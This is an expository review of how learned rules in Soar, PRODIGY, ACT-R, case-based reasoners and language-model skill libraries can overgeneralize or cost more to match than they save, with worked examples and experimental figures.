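The other way to get the rule exactly right is to add conditions that disable it wherever it would give a poor plan. The route rule would then not apply if the agent knew that the pursuer was in region X, region Y, or any other region from which it could intercept the agent. Tambe and Rosenbloom give two reasons why this becomes intractable. First, the route is long and the pursuer can threaten it from many places, so finding them all takes a great deal of computation, most of it for situations that will never come up. Second, each condition adds to the work of matching the rule, until the agent may run more slowly than before learning.

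In harder domains, it may be impossible to specify exact conditions. Tambe and Rosenbloom cite chess endgames, where it isn't feasible to work out in advance every position in which a learned plan is right. In other domains, the agent doesn't yet have the relevant knowledge when it learns the rule. They therefore think exact conditions suit only relatively simple domains.

AI researchers call a broader form of this difficulty the qualification problem. Whether an action succeeds can depend on a very large number of circumstances. One well-known answer replaces all the exceptions with a single condition, "nothing abnormal is going on", which the system assumes is true unless separate rules prove otherwise. Tambe and Rosenbloom object that this leaves open how to limit the reasoning those rules require, which matters a lot for an agent being pursued.

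Their own first proposal is an approximation that replaces the route rule's dozens of disabling conditions with one: the rule stops applying whenever the agent has any knowledge of the pursuer's position. Learning and matching this condition takes little computation, but it makes the rule too narrow. If the agent repeats its original trip and knows that the pursuer is far away, the route is still the best one, yet the agent has to plan from scratch. The agent also can't use the disabled rule in an emergency, when a mediocre plan would be better than none.

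### Checking a plan after retrieving it

The next proposal deals with the emergency by applying the same rough condition later, as a filter. The rule fires, and the agent retrieves the plan before checking the condition. If the condition matches, the agent marks the plan as possibly poor. It can then replan if it has time, or ignore the mark and run if it is in danger.

Tambe and Rosenbloom suggest two sources for such filters. One is the set of assumptions behind the original plan. If the agent planned its route assuming it had no information about the pursuer, it can store that assumption with the rule and check later whether it still holds. The other is the agent's surroundings. If the agent retrieves a hiding plan and notices a larger, closer wall in front of it, it has a reason to doubt the plan.

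Moving the condition doesn't make it more accurate. The agent still throws away good routes whenever it happens to know where the pursuer is. The final proposal, cascaded filters, adds a more exact check that runs only when the rough filter has matched:

- For a route, the rough filter is "the agent knows the pursuer's position". The exact check simulates the trip to find out whether the pursuer would intercept the agent from there.
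- For a hiding plan, the rough filter is "there is a wall in front of the agent". The exact check establishes that the wall is close and that the agent could really hide behind it, which it couldn't if the pursuer stood between it and the wall.

The agent replans if the exact check confirms the problem, and otherwise keeps the retrieved plan. In both Groundworld examples, the check confirmed the problem and the agent found the better plan. Soar can also learn from the outcome, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the check in a similar situation.

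The exact check is feasible because the simulation uses only the pursuer position that the agent knows about now. To learn exact conditions in advance, the agent would have to consider every position the pursuer might ever occupy.

### When the second check pays for itself

The second check takes time too. Let D be the time it takes to plan from scratch, V₁ the time for a check that clears the plan, and V₂ the time for a check that finds it poor. With the rough filter alone, the agent replans after every alarm, which takes D. With cascaded filters, a false alarm takes only V₁, but a correct alarm takes V₂ + D.

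If p is the share of alarms that are correct, the average cost per alarm with cascaded filters is p(V₂ + D) + (1 − p)V₁. This is less than D when

p < (D − V₁) / (V₂ + D − V₁).

Cascaded filters therefore do better when the rough filter often raises false alarms and checking a plan takes much less computation than making one. If the rough filter is nearly always right, the agent should replan as soon as that filter raises an alarm. Checking a plan may in general take less computation than making one, but in the worst case it is just as hard.

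Tambe and Rosenbloom measured these times for five routes of decreasing length. The table lists them in simulation cycles, and its last column gives the value of p above which the second check is no longer worthwhile.

| Route | Planning from scratch (D) | Check clears the plan (V₁) | Check finds it poor (V₂) | Speedup on a false alarm | Slowdown on a correct alarm | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
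| 1 | 340 | 30 | 11 | 11.3 times | 1.03 times | 0.96 |
| 2 | 276 | 38 | 11 | 7.3 times | 1.04 times | 0.95 |
| 3 | 234 | 35 | 6 | 6.7 times | 1.02 times | 0.97 |
| 4 | 176 | 26 | 8 | 6.7 times | 1.04 times | 0.95 |
| 5 | 83 | 16 | – | 5.2 times | – | – |

The fifth route is so short that the agent can already see any pursuer close enough to threaten the route. When the agent sees one, it abandons the route and hides, so there was no failed check to measure.

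On the other four routes, the second check would be worthwhile even if about 95 percent of the alarms were correct. The actual share ranged from about 44 percent on the longest route to 28 percent on the shortest. On the longest route, these figures imply that the agent would spend an average of about 171 cycles per alarm with cascaded filters, about half the 340 it would spend if it replanned every time.

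The margin is smaller for hiding plans, which are quick to make. Planning from scratch takes 14 cycles, and a check takes 3, whatever the outcome. Tambe and Rosenbloom put the limit on p at 73 percent, although their formula gives 79. Both figures are well above 25 percent, their estimate of the share of correct alarms. For cases where planning is even quicker, they suggest that the agent could estimate the planning time first and skip the check if replanning would take less time.

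These numbers are strong evidence for cascaded filters, but they come from one simulated world and a handful of problems. Tambe and Rosenbloom knew of no general way to predict how accurate a rough filter would be in a new domain, so a designer would have to measure it again. Their comparison also covers only cases where the rough filter matches. A filter built on one assumption protects the agent only when that assumption fails. The hiding filter, for instance, matches when there is a wall in front of the agent. If the closer hiding place were behind the agent instead, the filter would not match, and the agent would run to the farther one without checking.

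## PRODIGY and Soar: learned rules that cost more than they save

The second check in Groundworld was worth making only because it saved more time than it took. The same is true of every learned rule, because an agent spends time testing a rule's conditions whether or not the rule fires. A rule can therefore be correct, lead to a good answer and still slow the agent down. This is called the utility problem, and much of the early work on it used Soar and the planner PRODIGY.

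### Minton's utility test

PRODIGY builds a plan by making four kinds of choice: which partial plan to extend, which goal to work on, which operator to use for that goal, and which objects to apply it to. From experience it learns control rules, which select, reject or prefer particular options. A good control rule keeps the planner out of dead ends, but the planner has to test the rule each time it faces a choice of that kind. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required the total benefit of applying a rule to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning component, turned this requirement into a formula:

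utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost

The average saving is the average time the rule saves when the planner uses it. The application frequency is the share of tests in which the rule's conditions hold. The match cost is the time each test of those conditions takes, whether or not they hold.

Suppose a planner schedules delivery carts in a hospital. After a plan fails, it learns to reject lift B for a cart if another cart needs that lift at the same time and has no other way to reach its floor. The rule is correct. To test it, the planner compares the cart with every other cart on the schedule, which takes 5 milliseconds. The conditions hold in one test out of 100, and the rule then saves 200 milliseconds of planning that would have led nowhere. Its utility is

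200 × 0.01 − 5 = −3 milliseconds per test.

Over 1,000 tests, the planner spends 5,000 milliseconds checking the rule and saves 2,000. The rule would break even if its conditions held in 2.5 percent of tests, or if each test took 2 milliseconds. The same rule could be worth keeping in a busier hospital, so reading it isn't enough to determine its utility.

Earlier researchers had tried to do roughly that. They usually counted a learned rule as efficient if it used only simple terms that a program could test directly. Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's 1988 book, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, recounts Minton's objection that this criterion doesn't account for how much computation it takes to run the rule.

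### Which rules PRODIGY kept

PRODIGY first picks out instructive choices from the trace of a solved problem: those that succeeded, those that failed, those that undid a goal it had already achieved, and those where every option but one failed. It derives a rule from the explanation of each, then simplifies the rule's conditions so that they take less time to test. It monitors the rule on later problems and discards it if testing takes more time than the rule seems to save. It typically keeps only about 20 percent of the rules.

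Minton's experiments used several hundred problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms as in STRIPS, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. In each domain, PRODIGY learned rules from training problems, went through a settling phase in which it only evaluated those rules, and then took on test problems of increasing difficulty. With the surviving rules, it ran two to three times as fast as without learning, and nearly as fast as with handwritten rules. In two of the three domains, it also beat a version that stored whole sequences of actions.

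Minton also examined how much the simplification and the selection contributed. Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical, so keeping every learned rule was a poor substitute for selecting among them. But the experiments gave selection favorable conditions. Minton ordered the training problems from easy to hard because PRODIGY learned its most useful rules from simple examples and overly specific ones from complicated ones. The simplification also relied on knowledge the designers had supplied for each domain.

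Measuring a rule's savings is difficult when the planner has other rules. Suppose two rules reject the same bad choice. Each saves 200 milliseconds on its own, but adding the second to a planner that has the first saves nothing. Zito-Wolf notes that ineffective rules can be credited with some of the savings that good rules produce, and PRODIGY may then misjudge both. *COMPOSER* describes a later learning system, built on the same planner, that replaced PRODIGY's estimates with a statistical method. It used hill climbing, a search that changes the planner only when the change appears to be an improvement, so a rule's value depends on what it adds to the rules already in place.

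Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices and conflicts between goals, and few came from successes. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) attributes this to recursion. To clear a block at the bottom of a tower, a robot has to remove the block above it, but it must clear that block first, and so on to the top. An explanation of that success repeats the same step for each block, so a rule compiled from it fits only towers of that height. Explanations of failures are less often recursive. Etzioni also built a program called STATIC, which derives control rules from the definition of a domain without solving any training problems. STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's domains, which suggests that the gains there didn't depend on experience.

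### Expensive chunks in Soar

Soar doesn't monitor the utility of its chunks. For several years this didn't seem to matter, because chunking reliably reduced the number of steps an agent needed. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, also measured how long each step took. They ran eight tasks before and after chunking and counted actions, the small changes that rules make when they fire.

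| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | About the same |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3.1 times slower |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 1.2 times slower |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4 times slower |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times faster |
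| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 times faster |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times faster |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times faster |

The agent took far fewer actions in every task, but in half of them this brought no overall gain. In Magic-square, just five chunks made the agent four times slower. Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only these four of several dozen tasks in Soar's history.

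The Grid task shows where the time goes. The agent has to travel between two points that are four moves apart on a large grid, and working memory lists the neighbors of each point. While solving the problem for the first time, the agent considers four neighbors at each of four steps, or 16 possibilities in all. It then learns this chunk:

- If the agent is at X, the destination is D, and a chain of four connections leads from X to D, prefer the first move in that chain.

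The chunk is correct and very general, since it works for any two points that are four moves apart. But Soar's matcher has to find every way of satisfying a rule's conditions. It can't use the agent's knowledge to decide where to look, and it can't stop at the first success. The first connection can match four neighbors of X, each of these has four neighbors of its own, and so on. The matcher therefore builds

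4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340

partial matches, which are combinations of facts that satisfy the conditions checked so far. It does this in a single step, where the original problem-solving needed four. In general, if each of n conditions can match b facts, the number of partial matches grows roughly as b to the power n.

The order of a rule's conditions affects its speed more than their number does, because testing a restrictive condition early rules out many combinations. Slow chunks averaged 23.2 conditions and fast ones 18.2, a small difference compared with the difference in time. When Tambe and colleagues replaced Soar's quick ordering method with one that found the best order, the slow chunks ran two to three times faster. However, finding that order could take up to an hour for one rule, and even with the best order, the search can still be exponential.

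### A restricted rule language

PRODIGY would have discarded the chunks that were slow to match. Tambe and colleagues rejected this approach because Soar agents can't inspect their own rules, and because they didn't want to build a fixed judgment about match time into the architecture. They similarly objected to a time limit on matching, because in an emergency it could cut off a rule that controlled an important device.

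They restricted what rules and working memory can express by allowing each attribute only one value. In the original Grid task, a point's "connected" attribute has up to four values, one for each neighbor, so the programmer has to replace it with four attributes: up, down, left and right. An unordered set of blocks becomes a list in which each block points to the next. Each condition can then match only one fact, so the number of partial matches can't exceed the number of conditions.

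From the same four-move trip, the agent now learns a narrow chunk that applies only when the destination lies up, right, up and right from its position. Matching this chunk takes four partial matches. An open grid has 25 destinations reachable in exactly four moves, so the agent needs 25 such chunks to cover the same destinations as the general chunk. Matching all 25 takes 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the general chunk. For trips of ten moves, the general chunk requires about 1.4 million partial matches, while 121 narrow chunks require 1,210. The general chunk requires more because matching it involves examining every route to each destination, although the agent needs only one.

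How much generality the agent loses depends on the task. In Magic-square, it learned five chunks with either representation. Those learned with the original representation raised total running time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds, while those learned with the restricted one cut it from 12.6 to 2.7. In the Eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, the agent needed 86 narrow chunks to cover the same situations as 11 general ones. The narrow chunks still cut running time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, while the general ones raised it from 28.7 to 34.6.

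These Eight-puzzle figures exclude the time the agent spent learning the extra chunks from additional practice problems, which the researchers chose by hand. The researchers therefore also ran both versions on 20 random puzzles, letting each learn as it went. The restricted version made more decisions because its chunks applied less often, but it finished every puzzle sooner.

The restriction helps least in a task like finding a particular leaf of a branching tree. Only one route leads to each leaf, so the general chunk wastes no effort on alternatives. The agent needs a separate narrow chunk for every leaf, and together these take as much matching as the general chunk. Tambe and colleagues still preferred narrow chunks because the general chunk can add all of this matching after a single learning episode, while narrow chunks add it only as the agent visits new leaves, and it may never visit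 most of them.

### Search control that the rule leaves out

In 1993, Kim and Rosenbloom found another reason a chunk can take more work than the reasoning it replaces. An agent often solves a problem quickly because control rules let it skip most of the options. Soar normally leaves the reasons for those choices out of the chunk's conditions, as PRODIGY did. Leaving them out can make a chunk slow to match as well as incorrect.

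Suppose a control rule on the grid makes the agent prefer the neighbor closest to its destination. The agent follows a single path, and its work grows in proportion to the path's length. The chunk records the four connections but not this preference, so when Soar matches the chunk, it searches every path of that length, including those that lead away from the destination.

To fix this, Kim and Rosenbloom included the control knowledge in the explanation from which the chunk is built. Each connection in the grid chunk must then lead to the preferred neighbor, so the matcher can drop the other three at once. Matching the chunk should then take no more computation than the problem-solving that produced it. This again makes the chunk less general, because it no longer applies to a route that must briefly lead away from the destination to get around a wall.

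*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* compares this kind of guarantee with the alternatives. Earlier methods, including Minton's, reduced the computation that learned rules required but couldn't ensure that a rule would require less than the original problem-solving. The restricted language gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the computation needed to match every rule, including those that programmers write. However, neither guarantee ensures that a rule is worth having. A rule that takes half as much computation to match as the original reasoning, but applies only one in every ten times it is checked, still fails Minton's test.

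### When the store itself is the problem

Rules that each take little time to match can also slow an agent down if it has enough of them. In a 5-by-5 version of the Grid task, the agent learned 142 narrow chunks, and each action then took about twice as long as before learning. Tambe and colleagues call this the average growth effect. They found that the number of chunks grew at most linearly with the number of decisions the agent made, and they speculated that parallel computers could handle the extra work.

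*Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) approached the problem through Rete, the algorithm Soar uses to match rules against facts. Rete saves partial matches so that it doesn't have to recompute them whenever one fact changes. For each condition after a rule's first, it has a junction that combines partial matches of the earlier conditions with facts that might satisfy the next one. A new fact activates every junction that could use it, even if the earlier conditions haven't matched and there is nothing to combine it with. If 10,000 learned rules include a closed door among their conditions, closing one door can trigger thousands of useless checks.

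In 1993 Doorenbos introduced right unlinking, which disconnects a junction from incoming facts while it has no partial matches to combine them with. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking for Matching a Large Number of Learned Rules* added the reverse, left unlinking, which disconnects a junction from incoming partial matches while it has no suitable facts. The two methods can interfere with each other, because if a junction had neither partial matches nor facts and Rete cut both connections, nothing could activate it again. The paper gives a way to combine them and proves that it minimizes the interference.

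Unlinking lets an agent keep all its rules while avoiding much of the work that idle ones cause. It helps little with an expensive chunk like the one in the Grid task, because that chunk's junctions handle hundreds of partial matches.

### Forgetting the wrong cases

Deleting stored knowledge seems a simpler way to keep a large store fast, and in PRODIGY it is fairly safe. A planner that discards a control rule can still solve the same problems, though perhaps more slowly. Deletion is riskier in case-based reasoning, where a system stores past problems with their solutions and adapts the most relevant one to a new problem. If the system can't also work out solutions from scratch, deleting a case can leave it unable to solve some problems.

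Smyth and Keane (1995) examined what happens when a case-based reasoning system deletes cases to save time in *Remembering To Forget*. A system for repairing office printers might have 200 cases about paper jams and one about a rare fault in the control board. The board fault comes up once a year, so a rule that deletes the least useful cases would remove its case early. The system could then no longer repair a faulty board, because none of the paper-jam cases can be adapted to it. It could instead delete half of the paper-jam cases and still repair every printer it could before.

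Smyth and Keane demonstrated this loss of competence (the range of problems a system can solve) in experiments. They proposed two deletion strategies that account for both competence and speed by considering which problems each case helps solve and whether another case could replace it. A case is pivotal if no other stored case can replace it, as with the faulty board, and the system deletes pivotal cases last. This approach preserved competence better than deleting cases at random or by their utility.

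However, *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found that Smyth and Keane's algorithm is sensitive to noisy cases. For example, it may treat a repair record with the wrong diagnosis as irreplaceable because no correct case resembles it. *Remembering to Add* proposed building a smaller store by choosing which cases to add, instead of deleting cases from a large one.

Faster retrieval can postpone the need to delete cases. Smyth and Keane call the slowdown from searching a large store of cases the swamping problem, and they point out that parallel retrieval delays it but doesn't eliminate it.

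A designer can tell whether a slowdown comes from one procedure or from the size of the store by removing procedures one at a time. If a single rule generates hundreds of partial matches, removing it or narrowing its conditions restores most of the lost speed, even in a small store. This was the case in Magic-square, where the agent had learned only five chunks. Removing any one of the 142 narrow Grid chunks would make almost no difference, because each adds only a little to the slowdown. In a case like Grid, the designer has to make matching more efficient or delete many procedures at once, and deletion is safe only if the agent can still solve the problems they covered.

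## ACT-R: a learned grammar rule applied to irregular verbs

PRODIGY discards learned rules that take too much computation, and Soar uses a new chunk as soon as its conditions match. In ACT-R, a new rule competes with the older rules it came from, and at first ACT-R almost always selects an older one. Niels Taatgen and John Anderson used ACT-R to model a common error in children's speech. Many children who have been saying "broke" start to say "breaked", and later return to "broke". Psychologists call the error overregularization and the temporary drop in performance U-shaped learning.

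### Merging two rules

ACT-R stores facts and production rules in separate memories. A fact's activation rises each time the agent encounters or uses the fact, then decays. The agent can't retrieve a fact whose activation is below a threshold. Often one rule requests a fact and the next rule uses it.

Production compilation merges two rules that fire in succession into one. The new rule includes the fact retrieved between them, so the agent no longer has to look it up. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, give the example of adding 1, 2 and 3. One rule requests the sum of the first two numbers, another requests the sum of that result and the third number, and the last gives the answer. After two mergers, the agent has a rule that answers 6 when the numbers are 1, 2 and 3.

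According to Taatgen and Lee, Soar or ACT* could use the same three rules to learn one that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people can't do even with long practice. ACT-R prevents this by letting each rule make at most one request to memory, which also keeps the merged rules small.

### How a narrower rule can still be too broad

A compiled rule is always more specific than the rules it was compiled from, but those rules may be extremely general. One general strategy is analogy, in which the agent retrieves an example from memory and applies its pattern to the current problem. To form the past tense of "smash", for example, the agent might retrieve "walk, walked" and apply the same pattern.

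1. The first rule copies the suffix -ed from the example into the answer.
2. The second rule finds that the example's stem is the same as the verb, so it uses "smash" as the stem.
3. Production compilation merges the two rules and builds in the suffix. The new rule is: if the goal is the past tense of a word, use the word as the stem and add -ed.

This rule is narrower than analogy, which works on many kinds of problem, but much broader than the single example it was compiled from. It has no condition that excludes irregular verbs. Analogy could already produce "breaked", but only when the agent happened to retrieve a regular example, whereas the compiled rule adds -ed every time it fires.

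Taatgen and Lee describe a similar case in a simulation of air traffic control. The agent lands a DC-10 on the short runway and remembers the success. Two general rules then retrieve that experience and repeat its action, and compilation combines them into one rule, "if you have to land a DC-10, land it on the short runway". This rule is too general, because the simulation allows the landing only when the runway isn't icy and the wind is below 40 knots. In *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson give a version of the rule that requires a dry runway but still leaves out the wind.

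Production compilation is partly to blame, although Taatgen and Lee blame only the strategy of reusing old experiences. On an icy day, the original strategy might have retrieved an earlier icy landing on the long runway. The compiled rule skips that search, so by the Soar manual's test, compilation has made the rule over-general.

### The past-tense model

The model in Taatgen and Anderson's *Why do children learn to say "Broke"?* (2002) started with three strategies. It could retrieve the verb's past tense from memory, form one by analogy, or leave the verb unchanged, using "break" as the past tense of "break".

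The input consisted of 478 verbs that children or their parents use. Only 89 are irregular, but these include most of the verbs used most often, so regular verbs made up 25 percent of the verb occurrences the model encountered. Every 2,000 simulated seconds, the model received two correct past tenses and had to produce one itself, which comes to about 1,300 attempts a month. It got no feedback on whether its answers were right, and it stored all of them in memory, including the wrong ones, alongside the forms it had received.

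Earlier models, most of them neural networks, had required more favorable training conditions. The first, from 1986, produced the U-shape when its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420. A later one hardly generalized unless at least half its verbs were regular. The networks also had to be given the correct answer to learn, though parents rarely correct children's grammar.

The model compiles a rule only after its parent rules have fired 25 times, and analogy seldom uses a regular example, so the -ed rule doesn't appear until the second month. By about the fourth month, the model prefers this rule to leaving verbs unchanged. From then on, it usually tries to retrieve a past tense and adds -ed if it can't find one. This produces the correct "smashed" but also the error "breaked".

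The model can also produce "breaked" when random noise in the choice between strategies lets the -ed rule go first, or when retrieval returns a "breaked" that the model stored earlier. These errors decline as "broke" appears more often and its activation rises. Retrieval remains the preferred strategy because adding a suffix is assigned extra effort, which represents the work of fitting the suffix to the sound of the word. The -ed rule never changes, but the model uses it less often, and eventually mainly for rare and new verbs.

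Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, similarly proposes that children make these errors when they can't recall the irregular form and add -ed instead. Adults do this too, for example when they say "strived" because "strove" is rare. Marcus assumes that a remembered form takes precedence over the rule, while in Taatgen and Anderson's model it does so because retrieval takes less effort.

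### Comparison with children

Both children and the model make more errors on rarer verbs. Marcus found a correlation of −0.34 between how often parents use an irregular verb and how often their children regularize it. The model's correlation is −0.59. Frequency therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the variation among verbs in children and 35 percent in the model (the squared correlations). Taatgen and Anderson attribute the difference to measurement, because they used the exact frequencies the model was trained on, while the figures for parents are noisy estimates. Children's errors may also depend on things the model leaves out, such as how a verb sounds.

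The timing of children's errors partly matches the model's. As in the model, two children, Adam and Sarah, began making the errors when they suddenly started marking many more regular verbs with -ed. But their errors increased more gradually than the model's and did not decline during the period studied. In other data from Marcus, errors decline slowly, from 4.2 percent in preschoolers to 2.5 percent in first graders and 1 percent in fourth graders.

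The U-shape also depends on how researchers count errors. They usually divide the number of correct irregular forms by the total of correct and regularized forms, leaving out unchanged verbs because these are hard to detect in children's speech. Suppose that in 100 attempts at irregular verbs, a child gets 60 right and leaves 40 unchanged. The score is 60 out of 60, or 100 percent. Later, the child still gets 60 of 100 right but regularizes 30 and leaves 10 unchanged. The score falls to 60 out of 90, or 67 percent.

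The model similarly shows hardly any dip in overall accuracy on irregular verbs, because "breaked" mostly replaces "break", which was also wrong. Its accuracy on regular verbs rises sharply at the same time. The over-general rule therefore does more good than harm, but counting only the new errors would hide this.

### Objections to the model

Taatgen and Anderson also ran the model with very few regular verbs and, separately, with no input, so that it had to invent its own past tenses. The results were similar each time, so a critic could say that the U-shape comes from the architecture and not from the language. Taatgen and Anderson reply that the input does matter. If a language had a suffix that took no effort to add, the model would apply the rule to every verb, and if no pattern fitted all words, the rule would have little use.

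The English -ing form fits poorly with the argument that length encourages irregular forms. Taatgen and Anderson mention -ing as a case where the rule fully dominates, yet it always adds a syllable. By that argument, the most common verbs should have acquired shorter forms, but they haven't. The past tense fits the argument better. Adding -ed to a verb that ends in d or t creates an extra syllable, and such verbs make up 35 percent of the irregular verbs but only 11 percent of the regular ones.

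Another objection is that the model ignores how words sound, so it can't produce errors like "brang", which is formed by analogy with "rang". Taatgen and Anderson answer that such errors are too rare to affect the basic curve and that a simple model makes the main forces easier to see. In *Constraints on Generalization* (2003), Taatgen and Dijkstra extended the model to cover these errors.

The simulation with few regular verbs tested whether a rule can form when most examples don't follow it. The German plural inspired this test, because the ending that some linguists consider the default is rare. With only 46 regular verbs, less than 5 percent of the words used, the model still learned the rule, slightly later than before. Linguists disagree about whether German has a default plural, but the simulation shows that the mechanism can turn an uncommon pattern into a general rule.

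The errors are less certain to fade. Ramscar and Yarlett present data showing that children can acquire correct forms without feedback, which supports the model's basic assumption. The model, though, settles on correct forms because all its outside input is correct and it receives two forms for each one it produces. With fewer outside examples, overregularization increases. Taatgen and Anderson acknowledge that nothing in the model guarantees that correct forms will be more active than its own mistakes.

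### How a new rule gains utility

When several rules match, ACT-R chooses between them by utility, a running estimate of how well each rule serves the agent's goals. The 2002 model used an older equation:

utility = PG − C + noise

P is the estimated probability that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal (5 in this model), and C is the estimated cost, usually measured in time. The model had no feedback on correctness, so saying "breaked" achieved the goal as well as saying "broke". The -ed rule ranked below retrieval because adding a suffix had a cost, which Taatgen and Anderson set at 0.6.

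Later versions of ACT-R use the equation

U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)].

U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth update, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 by default according to huxianyin's *Utility Learning* (2020). R(n) is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward, as cld5070 explains in *Introduction to ACT R*. At the default rate, each update moves the utility a fifth of the way toward R(n).

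A new rule has no results of its own, so ACT-R updates it whenever the same two parents fire in succession and compilation creates the rule again. The parent's utility then takes the place of R(n). If the new rule starts at 0 and the parent's utility is 10, the first three re-creations give:

- 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2
- 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6
- 3.6 + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 4.88

After n re-creations, the new rule's utility is 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which reaches 8.9 after ten. Because choices are noisy, the agent sometimes selects a rule with lower utility. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson give the probability of selecting a rule as proportional to e^(U/t), where U is the rule's utility and t is the amount of noise. With t at 0.5, a typical value, the new rule would be chosen over its parent about once in 28,000 choices after three re-creations and about once in 10 choices after ten.

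Once the agent starts using the rule, the rule receives its own rewards. If it reaches the same result sooner than its parent, ACT-R subtracts less time from each reward, and the rule's utility can rise above 10.

### What slow adoption prevents

If ACT-R compiles a rule from a single unusual episode, the rule's utility stays close to zero unless the same steps keep recurring. The agent also tries the rule only occasionally at first, so it can find a mistake before relying on the rule. If a rule with a utility of 8.9 leads to a failure with a reward of 0, its utility drops to 7.1, and the agent then chooses it over its parent only about once in 300 choices.

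The 2002 model introduced new rules differently, giving them a lower initial value than their parent rules and extra noise that faded over time. This also effectively removed a poor rule the model had compiled, which left verbs unchanged, because the rule didn't gain enough value before the noise faded.

These delays filter out rarely useful rules, but those may not be the wrong ones. The commuter who drove past the closed school had about thirty successful trips in six weeks, more than enough to establish a rule with a missing condition. If an error doesn't reduce the reward, more practice only strengthens the rule. A listener understands "breaked", so a child who says it gets much the same reward as for "broke". A slow but successful method can also keep earning rewards, as in Luchins's water-jar problems.

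Even a reward that reflects every error may not stop overgeneralization, because a rule has one utility for all the situations it covers. Suppose a rule gets a reward of 10 in 19 cases out of 20 and 0 in the other. Its utility will settle around 9.5. If the alternative always gets 8, the agent will usually choose the rule, even in the case where it always fails. Utility affects how often the agent uses a rule, but not the conditions under which the rule matches.

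### Changing the conditions directly

Anderson's earlier theory, ACT*, had two mechanisms that did change a rule's conditions. Generalization dropped conditions or replaced constants with variables. From "for walk, say walked" and "for jump, say jumped", it could form a rule that adds -ed to any verb. Discrimination, which Taatgen and Lee call specialization, added conditions or replaced variables with constants. After the error "breaked", it could restrict the rule to verbs other than "break", so the rule would still produce "smashed".

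Discrimination corrects the rule only where it is wrong, but the agent has to know that a particular use was a mistake and work out which feature of the situation mattered. A child whom nobody corrects may not know that a use was a mistake, and Robo-Soar needed a human to point out the relevant feature. According to Taatgen and Lee, Anderson gave up ACT*'s knowledge compilation because it had little empirical support and gave the system too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent it into endless loops or made it stop too early.

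ACT-R can handle exceptions by adding specific rules alongside the general one. *Generate English Past Tense* (huxianyin, 2020) describes a tutorial version of the past-tense task in which the programmer's rules are not allowed to mention any suffix. The model learns a general -ed rule and specific rules such as "for have, say had". Each specific rule needs a correct example in memory, so these rules can't prevent errors on exceptions the agent has never encountered.

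## Language-model agents that write skills from their own traces

A language-model agent can write a general procedure after one run and load it for the next task, whereas ACT-R compiles its -ed rule only after the parent rules have fired 25 times. Soar finds a chunk's conditions by tracing rule firings back from a result, but a language model reads the record of a task and writes down what looks important.

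### From a finished task to a stored skill

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund a lamp that arrived broken. Most systems that learn skills would follow roughly these steps.

1. The agent does the task. It looks up the order, refunds $30 to the customer's card and sends an email. The trace lists each tool call and its result.
2. A program, a person or a language model judges the outcome. Here, the payment system confirms the refund.
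3. A model summarizes the trace, noting which steps worked and which caused errors.
4. A model writes the skill. The name might be "refund-damaged-item" and the description "Use when a customer reports a damaged item". The body lists the steps, with blanks for the customer's name and the order number.
5. The system verifies the skill, for instance by comparing each step with the trace or by having an agent use it.
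6. The system stores the skill where agents can find it.
7. When later traces add to the skill or contradict it, the system revises it.

Overgeneralization mostly happens at step 4. The lamp cost $30, and the customer reported the damage after two days. The shop may require a manager's approval for refunds above $200, or refuse claims after a month, but the trace contains no evidence of either rule.

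Designers often encourage the model to leave details out. The prompt in *SkillComposer* (2026) calls for a skill with a name "as general and abstract as possible" and no specific details from the original task. The rule-writing prompt in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) forbids conditionals and phrases like "if needed". The resulting rules guide a model only while it trains on the same task, where a missing condition can do little harm, but the same policy would be risky in a permanent library. The prompt in *SkillForge* (2026) instead has the model use failed traces to state more precisely when a skill applies.

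### Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory

In Voyager, a Minecraft agent, GPT-4 writes each program and revises it for up to four rounds using the game's feedback. A second copy of GPT-4 uses the agent's inventory and other status information to judge whether the task is complete. Voyager adds only the programs that pass this check to its library.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested the skill library by moving the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four new tasks, three times each. With the library, the agent succeeded every time and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without it, the agent averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed once.

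A program can pass the check and still depend on the surroundings it was written in. In one example, a stone-shovel program runs out of wood for sticks, and GPT-4 fixes it by having it mine an acacia log. Any wood would work, but in an oak forest the program would search for acacia within 32 blocks and find none.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to web browsing. A model extracts common subtasks from past runs, such as searching for a product, and turns them into workflows by replacing values like "dry cat food" with blanks. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent with workflows solved 35.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for an agent that saw the pages in the same format but had no workflows.

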